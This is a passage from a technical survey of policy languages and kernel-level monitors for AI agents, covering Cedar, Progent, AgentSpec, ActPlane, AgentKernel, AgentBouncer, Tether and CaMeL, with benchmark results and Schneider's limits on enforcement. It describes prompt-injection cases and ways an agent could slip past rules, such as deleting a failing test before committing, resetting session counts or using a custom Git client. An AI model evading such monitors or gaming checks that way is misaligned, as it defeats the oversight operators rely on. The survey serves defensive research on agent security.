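Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Its rules are about a principal (the user or program making a request), an action and a resource. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a to-do list application in which one rule forbids interns from creating lists.

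AWS also uses Cedar for agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service in which a gateway between an agent and its tools checks every request against policies. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool is an action, the principal is the authenticated user or account, and the resource is the gateway. The thing the agent is about to change, such as a customer's order, appears only in the tool's arguments.

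AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule for a tool that pays refunds. Without the long identifiers, it amounts to this:

```
permit(principal, action == "process_refund", resource)
when { username == "John" && amount < 500 };
```

Cedar tests every rule against each request. This one applies if the request is for the refund tool, the user is John and the amount is below 500. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, so it refuses any request that no rule covers. The order of the rules doesn't matter. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, facts about the user come from a login token that the model can't alter, whereas the model chooses the tool's arguments, such as the amount.

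Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error. This is safe for a "permit" rule, but if Cedar ignores a "forbid" rule, another rule may allow the request. AgentCore reduces this risk by checking each rule against the tool descriptions before the rule is used.

Open Policy Agent, whose name doesn't refer to AI agents, is a more general engine. An application sends it a structured document about a request, and rules written in a language called Rego can refer to any field in that document. A typical rule names a user, an action and a resource, much as in Cedar, but a harness could also include a list of earlier tool calls if it kept one. *Cedar* (2024), a paper by Cedar's developers, found that Cedar ran far faster than Rego. It also rated Cedar's policies as equally or more readable, but called that rating subjective.

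Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, which makes rules fast to evaluate and possible to analyse mathematically. But it also means that the same request always gets the same answer, whatever the agent did before (InfoQ, 2026). For example, a Cedar rule can limit each refund to $500 but can't stop an agent from paying fifty of them.

### Progent and AgentSpec

Two research systems have policy languages designed for tool calls. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, check for a value in a list or match a pattern in text.

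In the Progent paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One rule allows the tool `send_slack_msg` when its `to` argument is `alice`. When the agent calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and tests the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call.

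One of the emails contains a prompt injection that leads the agent to try to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt and returns an explanation. The agent then posts the summary as planned. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, using policies that a model wrote for each task. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires, such as one that steers an agent towards a particular seller's product. Progent also doesn't cover harm in the agent's written replies.

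AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), adds a choice of responses. Its introductory rule is about bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

In the example, the user wants to send $100 to his son Bob, and the rule guards against sending it to a different Bob. Just before a transfer, AgentSpec runs the check, a function that returns true or false. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient isn't a family member, the agent pauses and the user decides. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider.

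In AgentSpec, a programmer can write any function as a check, including one that uses the user's request and the agent's history. This makes AgentSpec very flexible, but most of a rule's meaning is then defined outside the rule. `is_to_family_member` doesn't work until somebody supplies a list of family members, and a list of first names would let through anyone who shares a first name with a relative.

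A check can also work as described and still flag harmless actions. In a test with a coding agent, an AgentSpec rule against a risky way of loading stored data flagged 24 programs, and the researchers judged all 24 harmless. Overall, AgentSpec intercepted more than 90% of the risky programs in the test. But the researchers had written the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the figure doesn't show how well the rules would handle risks nobody had described.

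### Rules about earlier actions

AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, in August 2026. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* lets an agent sell shares only if, within the past hour, a tool approved the sale of the same number of shares in the same company. The gateway keeps a record of each call and its result. When the agent asks to sell, the engine searches this record for a matching approval, using a condition that begins `formerly within 1h`. Other conditions can count earlier calls, add up amounts or require that nothing has happened since a certain event.

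The record covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a limit on the number of calls does not stop a determined caller, who can reset the count by starting a new session. A rule that requires an earlier approval fails more safely, because a new session contains no approvals. Neither kind of rule can use events from more than 24 hours ago.

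ActPlane's rules refer to programs, files and network connections instead of tools. Its version of "run the tests before committing", for a project in the Go programming language, begins as follows:

`kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0`

Here `exec` means starting a program, and `exits 0` means the program finished successfully. A fuller version requires the tests to have passed since the last change to a Go source file. ActPlane keeps a record of a successful test run until such a file changes. If the agent then tries to commit without testing again, ActPlane, which enforces its rules in the kernel, stops the program.

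*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. A policy can combine facts about the proposed action, earlier events, data classifications and people's roles in an organisation. It can also follow chains of any length, such as a line of managers or a series of copies of a file. Evaluation always ends with a single answer, which matters because the monitor must decide before the action goes ahead.

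### Two policies in seven languages

The table shows how far each language gets with "run the tests before committing" and "do not share sensitive data".

| Language | What a rule can refer to | Tests before committing | No sharing of sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, in AgentCore | The user, the tool and its arguments | No, because it has no memory | Only by limiting recipients or using a separate detector |
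| Rego, in Open Policy Agent | Anything in the document it receives | If the harness records tests and edits | If the document states what is sensitive |
| Progent | A tool and its arguments | Not with a fixed policy | Only by limiting recipients or matching text |
| AgentSpec | An event, plus any check a programmer writes | Through a check that reads the history | Through a check that decides what is sensitive |
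| Dogwood | As in Cedar, plus earlier calls in the session | If editing, testing and committing are separate tools | By limiting what may follow a call that reads sensitive data |
| ActPlane | Programs, files, connections and their order | Yes | By following data from files that somebody has named |
| Datalog | Actions, events, roles and classifications | If the monitor records the events | If somebody has classified the data |

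Even in a language that can express the testing policy, somebody has to name the test command, define a pass and decide which edits make an earlier result out of date. In the project behind the ActPlane rule, the agent is supposed to test every part of the code, but the rule appears to accept any successful run of `go test`, including one that covers a single part. An agent could also satisfy the rule, against its writers' intent, by deleting a failing test, running the rest and committing.

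"Do not share sensitive data" is harder because its main terms are undefined. Somebody has to decide which data is sensitive, who may receive it and whether, for example, uploading it to a private project counts as sharing. A policy language can't supply the meaning of "sensitive". AgentSpec's example checks include `contains_sensitive_info`, but a programmer still has to write that function.

A policy can leave the decision to a detector. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies can use the results of a tool that detects sensitive information. One of AWS's examples permits a bank transfer only if the tool finds no account numbers in the accompanying text. This is useful, but it makes the detector part of the trusted computing base, so any detection errors become enforcement errors. Finding an account number also doesn't show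 whether the recipient should have it.

A policy can also refer to where data came from instead of how sensitive it is. For example, one statement in the study of GitHub projects prohibits data from .env, a file where developers often keep secrets, from reaching the network. A monitor that tracks data between files and programs can enforce this without having to identify secrets. But it will miss a key pasted into another file and block a harmless setting stored in .env.

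### What no monitor can enforce

Some policies can't be enforced by monitoring a program as it runs, whatever language they are written in. The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered a monitor that follows one execution of a program, step by step, and stops the program if the next step would break the policy. The monitor has no information about what the program would have done later or in other circumstances.

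Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A policy divides all possible executions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It is a safety property if every unacceptable execution reaches a point, after finitely many steps, where no continuation can make it acceptable. The monitor can detect the violation at that point but not before, when the program might still comply.

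The testing policy is a safety property because an agent breaks it at the moment it commits untested code. "Update the documentation when behaviour changes" is not a safety property if it has no deadline, because the agent could always update the documentation later, so a monitor could never detect a violation.

Adding a deadline often solves this problem. For example, one of ActPlane's published rules is for a project where the agent must regenerate some code after changing a file that defines the data format. The rule makes the commit the deadline and warns the agent if it hasn't regenerated the code by then.

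Schneider's result also means that a monitor cannot enforce information-flow policies in the strict sense. A program leaks a secret if its output would have been different had the secret been different. Testing this requires comparing at least two executions, but a monitor observes only one. It can instead enforce a more restrictive rule, such as refusing all network access once a program has read the secret. That prevents the leak but also blocks messages unrelated to the secret.

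A monitor also can't enforce a distinction that never appears in what it observes, such as who really wrote the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

These limits apply to a monitor that can only watch an agent and stop it. AgentSpec can also run a preset action, so it could run the tests itself instead of just refusing the commit. Another approach is to check code before it runs. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes each action as Scala code, and a compiler checks all of it, including which tools and data the code may use. The compiler examines every path through the code rather than only a single execution.

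In one example, the agent's code subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance doesn't change. A monitor that detected only the second step would have acted after the balance had changed. The method works only if the agent writes its actions in a language with such a compiler, which excludes most of what coding agents do in a shell.

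### From English to a formal rule

Even if a policy is enforceable and the language can express it, the rule may not match the policy. In AWS's refund example, the English requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule requires the amount to be below 500. Cedar would enforce the rule as written and refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is small and makes the rule too strict, but the same mistake in a "forbid" rule could allow something the operator wanted to block.

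An AWS tool uses a language model to translate English into Cedar rules, and a checker confirms that each rule refers to real tools and arguments. A mathematical analysis then looks for logical errors, such as a rule that never applies because it requires a customer to be in two mutually exclusive groups. The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, it shows that adding a condition to an exception loosened a rule, although the edit looked like a tightening. The new version permits, for example, an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version would have blocked.

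These checks prove facts about the formal rules, not that the rules match the English. The refund rule would pass every check because it refers to a real tool, contains no contradiction and allows some requests but not others. AWS lists a separate step for checking that a policy matches the requirement. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* similarly notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

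Current models have little trouble writing the notation. Zheng and colleagues had a Codex agent translate the 607 policies from their study that ActPlane could enforce. Every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. The job took 34 minutes and cost about three cents per policy.

Getting the meaning right was harder. In a later test, a Claude agent translated 38 of the policies into rules, and the researchers applied the rules to recorded sessions. ActPlane wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 sessions that followed the policies, in 17 cases because a rule was too broad. It also failed to correct 28 of the 114 violations, partly because some rules were too narrow. After the agent saw the evidence from those 28 failures and revised its rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of them correctly. This shows that the rules are easy to repair once someone has found the mistake, but the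 researchers tested the revised rules on the same sessions, so we don't know how they would do on new cases.

Wang and colleagues had mixed results when an older model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the AgentSpec rules. The rules caught about 87% of risky programs. For a household robot, nearly all the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed about 29% of the hazards.

### Mutual entailment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard, called mutual entailment, for correctly translating a natural-language policy into a formal one. The two policies must permit and forbid the same actions in every situation the system can reach. If the formal policy is too permissive, the agent can do harm, and if it is too strict, the agent can't do its job. The refund rule is too strict because it forbids a $500 refund that the natural-language policy permits.

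Nobody can check the standard directly. A computer can compare two formal policies, but N is written in English, which is ambiguous, so someone has to interpret it first. If a model interprets it, the model may make mistakes or give different answers on different occasions, so the result is only probably correct. Writing a formal version of N to compare with P doesn't help much, because someone would still have to check whether that version matches the English.

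The paper suggests three ways to relax the standard and treats each as an open research problem. One is to define terms such as "sensitive" and "trusted site" before checking whether the two policies agree. Another is to restrict the form of the English or of the rules so that they can be compared more reliably. The third is to accept limited disagreement and keep refining the rule as the task develops.

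In the meantime, operators can test a rule on examples. For many of its rules, AWS's guide to Dogwood lists short sequences of requests and the decision each should receive. Anyone who understands the policy can review such a list without learning the language, and a test at exactly $500 would have exposed the error in the refund rule. AWS also lets operators run a rule in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. Both methods can reveal disagreements, but neither can prove that none remain.

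A mutual entailment check also does not test whether the natural-language policy itself is adequate. A formal rule that exactly matched the developer's request to publish a project on GitHub would still have allowed the API key to leak.

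## Can the kernel enforce rules that depend on the task?

To enforce "run the tests before committing", a monitor needs facts about the project and must catch every commit, including those made inside scripts. The agent or a developer usually has those facts, but the kernel is better able to catch the commits.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents while they act, rates kernel enforcement as the hardest to bypass but recommends it only as a backstop to monitors that have more context.

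Several systems from 2026 try to combine an understanding of the task with low-level enforcement. A person or model that understands the task writes the rule, and a component in or near the kernel enforces it, where child processes can't avoid it. ActPlane, which surveyed the instruction files of 64 projects, is a full example of this approach.

### The parts of an ActPlane rule

An ActPlane rule restricts how one thing on the computer may affect another. The table shows the full version of the testing rule, which Zheng and colleagues took from a Go project called cc-connect.

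| Part | In this rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `exec "claude"`, with the label AGENT | The Claude Code program and whatever it starts |
| Target | `exec "git" "commit"` | Starting Git with the argument "commit" |
| Effect | `kill` | End the process |
| Gate (optional) | `unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0 since write "**/*.go"` | Make an exception if the tests have passed since the last change to a Go file |
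| Reason | An instruction to run the tests first | The message that the agent receives |

A source can also be a file or a network address, and a target can be an operation such as writing a file or opening a connection. Some gates depend on a process's ancestry instead of order. For example, a rule can let a process write to a folder only if a particular program started that process.

ActPlane's rules can have three effects. With "block", the kernel refuses the operation before it happens, and the agent can try something else. With "kill", ActPlane ends the process just after the operation that triggered the rule. With "notify", the operation goes ahead and the agent gets a message. When a model translated the survey's policies into rules, 66% of the resulting clauses used "notify", 29% "block" and only 5% "kill", so most clauses remind the agent of something instead of stopping it.

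The choice between "block" and "kill" matters when a single operation does the damage, because ending a process doesn't restore a file it has just deleted. "Kill" is more reasonable for commits, since starting Git changes nothing in the project and ActPlane can presumably end the process before Git records anything.

### From a rule to a check in the kernel

A compiler outside the kernel turns the rules into compact tables of patterns, labels and rule numbers. An eBPF program in the kernel reads the tables whenever a process starts or ends, makes a network connection, or opens, reads, writes or deletes a file. The program is the same for every policy, so adding a rule changes only the tables. The program can hold 128 rules, and the most heavily regulated project in the survey had 66 policies.

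To enforce a rule about earlier events, the kernel needs some memory of them. ActPlane doesn't search a log. It attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses, and updates the labels as events happen. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, the main updates are:

- When process p starts process q, L(q) becomes L(q) ∪ L(p).
- When process p reads file f, L(p) becomes L(p) ∪ L(f).
- When process p writes file f, L(f) becomes L(f) ∪ L(p).

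ActPlane stores each set of labels as a 64-bit number with one bit per label, so the processor can combine two sets in one operation. Spreading never removes labels, so a rule can depend on something that happened much earlier in the session. For instance, a process that reads a .env file gets that file's label, and a rule can then stop it from connecting to an outside address. The label shows that information from the file may have reached the process, not that the process is about to send it.

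### A commit, event by event

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a project that uses the rule above.

1. ActPlane loads the rule before the agent starts and gives the agent's process the AGENT label. Every program the agent starts inherits the label.
2. The agent edits a Go file. The kernel reports the write, and ActPlane closes the gate, so any earlier test run no longer counts.
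3. The agent runs the tests and one fails. ActPlane reads the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. The code isn't 0, so the gate stays closed.
4. The agent runs a release script that it wrote earlier, and the script tries to commit. The harness has received only a request to run the script. The kernel receives a request to start Git with the argument "commit", from a process with the AGENT label. The gate is closed, so ActPlane kills the process.
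5. The eBPF program reports the rule's number. A program outside the kernel looks up the reason, and the harness passes it to the model.
6. The agent corrects its code and runs the tests again. They finish with exit code 0, and ActPlane opens the gate.
7. The agent runs the release script again, and this time ActPlane lets Git commit. The next change to a Go file will close the gate again.

Without the gate's last clause, which begins with "since", one successful test run would allow every later commit in the session. The tests also have to run among the agent's own processes, so a developer who runs them in another window presumably doesn't open the gate.

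### Who writes the rule, and when

ActPlane lets an agent add rules for itself while it works. This is useful because the agent learns things about the project that nobody wrote down, but a prompt injection might lead the agent to try to remove a rule.

ActPlane therefore groups processes into nested policy domains. Each domain covers a process and its descendants, and its policy consists of the parent domain's rules plus any local ones:

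policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) ∪ local(D)

For example, a main agent could give a sub-agent an extra rule against deleting data files. The sub-agent could restrict itself further but could not drop that rule. A checker in the kernel rejects any proposed change that would alter an inherited rule. It also rejects less obvious workarounds, such as adding a label that would satisfy the rule's "unless" condition.

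The guarantees depend on when ActPlane loads a rule. Rules loaded before the agent starts have higher authority, whether a person or a model wrote them, and the agent can't weaken them. Zheng and colleagues promise only that rules the agent adds later will help if it means to comply but makes mistakes. In the worst case, a compromised agent adds no rules, and only those loaded before it started apply.

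ActPlane also leaves the compiler out of its trusted computing base, on the grounds that a compiler bug could weaken only the agent's own rules. That seems too generous, because the compiler also processes the policy loaded before the agent starts, and a bug could weaken those rules too.

A deeper difficulty is deciding who should write the rules. In the survey, nearly all the policies that needed a memory of earlier events also depended on facts about the project or the task. The agent can readily supply those facts, but the rules it writes get the weaker guarantee. A separate model could read the project first and write rules with higher authority, but the project's files may contain a prompt injection. A model that reads only the user's request avoids this danger but misses much of the context.

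*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model propose whether the agent can use each listed file or folder freely, not at all, or only if it sends no data out afterwards, but a person must confirm every choice. The system makes the agent's program wait until the kernel has the complete policy. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes who authorised a policy, but not whether that person chose well. They didn't test how people would handle the decisions.

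### How much did ActPlane improve compliance?

In their main test, Zheng and colleagues used the 38 translated policies mentioned earlier, from 15 projects. For each policy, a model wrote two recorded sessions that complied and three that broke it: one through a direct tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless when the agent ran it. The researchers replayed these 190 sessions, let the agent continue for up to five more steps, and had a model judge the outcome. They reviewed the uncertain judgements and 50 random ones, and agreed with all of them.

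The evaluation compared ActPlane with three monitors that check tool calls, including FIDES, a 2025 research system that tracks data between calls. It also tested a version of ActPlane that gave the agent no reasons.

| System | How it decides | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions left alone, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A model judges each tool call | 44 | 48 |
| Tool patterns | Fixed patterns match the text of each call | 38 | 48 |
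| FIDES | Labels follow data between tool calls | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without reasons | Kernel checks, with only a generic refusal | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | Kernel checks, with a reason | 86 | 58 |

ActPlane corrected 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three tool-call monitors, and 3.2 times as many as its own version without reasons. It also came first in a repeat of the test with a different model.

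Most of the advantage came from the indirect violations. All the systems did about equally well on direct ones, but the tool-call monitors caught almost none of those hidden in harmless-looking files. The researchers made two-thirds of the violations indirect, so the advantage would probably be smaller for an agent that usually runs its commands directly.

When ActPlane detected a violation, the agent went on to comply in 98% of cases if it was given a reason and 31% if it wasn't. Detection rates were similar, at 77% with reasons and 75% without. An operating system usually returns only "permission denied", with no guidance on what to do next.

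But this test measures compliance, not whether harm was prevented. The judge counted a violation as corrected if the agent became aware of it and could try to comply. A silent refusal may still protect a file even if the agent never finds out why, but a "notify" rule without a message has no effect on the agent. This probably explains part of the gap between the two versions and why the silent one interfered with only one compliant session.

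The researchers also tested ActPlane on complete programming tasks from the OctoBench benchmark, using only the 21 of 217 tasks that had requirements a kernel monitor could enforce. Compared with no enforcement, ActPlane raised scores by 9.9 points on the user's specific requests and 9.7 points on implementation and testing, but only 2.8 points on compliance items. With so few tasks, these results are suggestive at best.

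### Safety rules for personal-assistant tasks

Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on the 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks in OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark in which finishing the task requires doing something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or falsifying financial records. Before each task, a model read the task description and wrote rules for that task. The agent could not weaken these rules because they had higher authority.

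Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of the tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

This is good evidence that a model can turn a visibly dangerous request into a kernel rule. It is weaker evidence about dangers that the task description doesn't mention, such as a prompt injection that the agent finds halfway through a task, because these descriptions asked for the unsafe actions. For 58 tasks, the model found nothing concrete to write a rule about.

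In some of the 28 failures, the harm was in a message, and in others it was in the contents of a file. In the rest, the agent changed something inside a separate service, such as a database. The model had written a suitable rule for those cases, but ActPlane didn't monitor the route the agent took.

### Speed, and a test by other researchers

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's tool calls and 6.5% to the time needed to build the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. No rule fired in any of these tests, so the figures don't include the overhead of a refusal.

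Cui and colleagues found much higher overheads when they compared a fixed version of ActPlane with their own system, ContractWarden. In tests that mostly opened, read and closed files, ActPlane added 33% to 61% overhead in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical one. ContractWarden added about 12% to 13% in the virtual machine and 36% to 62% on the physical one.

These results are consistent with each other. In ActPlane's own measurements, opening a file took 0.58 microseconds normally, 1.24 with one rule and 13.4 with 100 rules. That is a large increase for a program that only opens files, but an agent spends most of its time waiting for a model, which takes seconds to respond. The added time would matter more for a large build or a search through many files.

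Cui and colleagues also checked ActPlane against 19 security properties. It passed nine, failed three, partly met four, didn't support two and handled the last one differently. One gap was that ActPlane checked a network connection when a program opened it but not each time the program sent data, so a program that connected before reading a restricted file could still send data afterwards. ContractWarden closes this gap by checking every send. They caution that the properties come from their own design goals, which favours ContractWarden, and that they ran each ActPlane test only once.

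### Operations that a rule doesn't match

ActPlane's rules match particular programs and operations, and an agent may be able to get the same result another way. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a custom Git client, which a rule about the program named "git" wouldn't match. The kernel would still receive the client's requests to write files and open connections, so an operator could write a rule about those. But that rule is further from what the user meant, and other programs may have good reasons to write to the same files.

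Moving a monitor from the harness to the kernel helps with complete mediation, because a script can no longer hide a commit that the rule describes. The rule may still fail to describe some commits, and ActPlane doesn't protect against someone who takes control of the kernel.

### ClawLess and its model of permissions

In ActPlane, whoever writes a rule chooses the operations. In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a mathematical model of permissions and have a compiler choose the system calls. They assume that an agent will eventually become malicious and can mount sophisticated attacks, so they don't rely on it to write or follow rules.

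The model contains entities, such as files, processes, network sockets and devices. It also has three scopes: the monitor, the agent, and an inner sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads. P(e, s) is the set of permissions that scope s has on entity e. The possible permissions are to read, write, append and refer to something, plus an unusual one called NoExecute, which means that the scope must not run the entity itself. A basic policy is that a less trusted scope never has more permissions than a more trusted one:

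P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

NoExecute is worded negatively to fit this order. A more trusted scope should be more careful about which code it runs, so it has more of these prohibitions. The permission to refer to something is meant for credentials, which an agent may need to use but shouldn't be able to read.

Some ClawLess rules depend on what has already happened. For example, once the agent has read a sensitive file, it may no longer write to an outbound network socket, even to send a message the user asked for.

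A solver called Z3 checks whether a configuration satisfies the policies. If a developer lets the agent run a downloaded script directly, Z3 reports a conflict with the policy that such scripts run in the inner sandbox. The compiler then translates permissions into system calls. Some calls need more than one permission, such as the call that copies a file straight into a network connection, which requires permission to read the file and to write to the connection.

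Z3 checks the configuration, but not the table that maps permissions to system calls or the code that enforces them, although Lu and colleagues describe the resulting policies as formally verified. ClawLess intercepts calls with a type of kernel hook that ActPlane uses only to observe events or to end a process afterwards. Lu and colleagues don't explain how a failed check would stop a call in time. They describe an implementation but give no results for attacks stopped, tasks completed or slowdown, so there is no evidence yet of how well ClawLess works.

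### AgentKernel's two stages

AgentKernel makes a new decision for each tool call. It first uses fixed rules to compare the call with the agent's permissions and with the tool's manifest, a list of the access that the tool's developer says it needs. If the rules can't decide, a language model checks whether the action fits the user's goal, and it may prompt a person for input. The result is an allowlist of files, network destinations and name look-ups for that one call.

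In the second stage, a privileged program installs the allowlist in the kernel before the tool starts. The list also covers every process the tool creates. If a tool described as a text formatter tries to open a private file, the attempt should fail even though the original call looked harmless. Afterwards, another component compares what happened with the agent's plan.

*AgentKernel* calls this guarantee "Semantic–Syscall Closure". It means that the processes belonging to a tool call t can make only the system calls in Allow(t), the set that the first stage permits for t, however the tool is implemented. According to the paper, this closes the gap between meaning and system calls.

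The property is useful because a separate list for each call can be much narrower than one sandbox for a whole session. But it guarantees only that a tool stays within its list, and it would hold even if the list allowed everything. The first stage alone determines whether the list matches what the user meant.

In the GitHub example, an accurate allowlist would include the project's files and GitHub, so the tool could upload the API key without violating it. AgentKernel also uses labels that record where data came from and how sensitive it is. It might therefore stop the upload, but only if some earlier component had labelled the configuration file as secret.

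The paper acknowledges that the guarantee depends on several assumptions. The agent must have no way to reach models, tools or storage except through AgentKernel, and the paper calls this "a deployment responsibility". Manifests must be accurate, but how to check them against a tool's real behaviour is an open question. A general shell would also need a very broad manifest to be of much use. The language model in the first stage is part of the trusted computing base, and nobody has yet established how well it resists manipulation.

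The description of the second stage is also not entirely consistent. According to it, a tool can't reach anything outside its list, yet the system pauses a process once it violates the list. If the pause comes after the system call, it has the same weakness as ActPlane's "kill".

The paper presents an architecture and leaves formal proofs and measurements of speed and security to future work. It has not yet shown that the design meets its goal of closing the gap.

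### Two systems that join tool calls to system calls

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) implements and evaluates an idea close to AgentKernel's. It pauses individual system calls while a language model evaluates them, instead of computing the whole allowlist in advance. The model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's explanation for that call and the operation the program is attempting, then judges whether the operation is necessary and whether it is safe. It refuses unsafe operations, and it requires higher confidence that an operation is safe when the operation seems less necessary.

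The same system call can therefore be allowed in one task and refused in another. AgentBouncer should let the agent add a line to the shell's settings file if the user asked it to change which folders the shell searches for programs, but not if the user asked for an edit to a project's README.

Asking a model about every call would take far too long, so AgentBouncer first applies 60 fixed rules that allow routine operations, such as running standard system programs, and reuses earlier answers within the same task. *Sandlock* (2026) divides the work similarly. Landlock and seccomp enforce the fixed rules, and a supervising program handles only decisions that depend on run-time events.

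Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks, which combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing them. The attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time without protection and 10.6% with AgentBouncer. AgentBouncer caused 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail, and the agent solved about as many ordinary programming tasks as before. One rival defence stopped a similar share of attacks, but the agent completed about 1% of its tasks with it. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task.

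AgentBouncer relies on a model's judgement, and about one attack in ten still succeeded. Reusing answers also assumes that a decision remains correct for the whole task. AgentBouncer might not help with the API key either. It can read the body of a web request, but Git uploads compressed data, and the upload is necessary and appears safe.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from system calls up to meaning. It runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds the command's network requests at a proxy. It then groups the system calls into actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload this file", and checks the actions against a policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards both. Because Tether checks the actions after the script has run, it doesn't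 have to predict what the script will do.

The policy rules are the same for every task, but the researchers set the sensitive files and permitted sites from each task's description. On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions that it could model fully, but also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers refined the policy using sessions from these benchmarks, so it might do less well on new sessions.

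Some of the false alarms show how much meaning is missing from system calls. When an agent searches every file on a computer for a word, the search program opens the secret files too. Tether has to assume the agent has read them, even if nothing from them appears in the results.

The 344 sessions also exclude the cases that Tether couldn't model. Among the other sessions the researchers could replay, 28% in one benchmark and 22% in the other required a judgement about content, which Sistla and colleagues say no formal monitor can make. One example is a back door in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

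## Can data be followed from one action to the next?

Access control decides whether an agent may read a file. Once the agent has read it, it can summarise the contents, copy them into another file or send them to any site it can reach. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, a sandbox controls only whether the agent gets the information. An operator who wants an agent to use a file without publishing it needs a rule about where the contents may go.

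Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, labels data by origin or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. ActPlane applies a simple version to processes and files, but most systems designed for agents label tool results and variables instead, which allows finer distinctions.

### A secret file and a public upload

A label usually covers confidentiality (who may read the data) and integrity (whether an outsider could have influenced it). Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, represent confidentiality as a set of permitted readers and integrity as either "trusted" or "untrusted". When a program derives z from x and y, the labels propagate:

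readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The result is trusted only if both x and y are trusted. Before data leaves the system, a monitor checks that every recipient is in the data's set of readers.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to write a set-up guide for her project, using a public README file and a private settings file.

| Step | Who may read the data | Who would receive it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
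| Read the README | Everyone | The agent | Allow |
| Read the settings file | Ana | The agent, working for Ana | Allow |
| Write a guide based on both | Ana | Nobody yet | Allow |
| Email the guide to Ana | Ana | Ana | Allow |
| Upload the guide to a public site | Ana | Everyone | Refuse |

The label stays with the data even if the guide is renamed or reworded. AppArmor's rules, by contrast, can't follow a secret once a program copies it to a file with another name.

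But the guide may be harmless, for example if the agent included the names of the settings but not their values. The label is then too strict, and someone with the authority has to relax it. Relaxing a confidentiality label is called declassification, and marking untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. For instance, Ana might endorse an email after reading it and agreeing with its instructions.

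Labels can also miss a flow. An agent might send one message when a bank balance is high and another when it is low. Neither message contains the balance, but the recipient learns something about it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls this implicit propagation. In explicit propagation, parts of the original data appear in the output, possibly in a changed form.

### How CaMeL runs a plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent between two models. A privileged model chooses the actions, and a quarantined model with no tools reads any untrusted text so that the privileged model never sees it.

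Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a CaMeL plan, which in simplified form is:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

1. The user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the team's chat and tell him about a meeting. The privileged model reads this request and the tool descriptions, then writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python.
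2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the first line and stores the messages in a variable. It records where they came from and who may read them. The privileged model never sees them.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model, which must return an email address. The address gets the same labels as the messages.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, it refuses the call, because the address came from messages that other people wrote.

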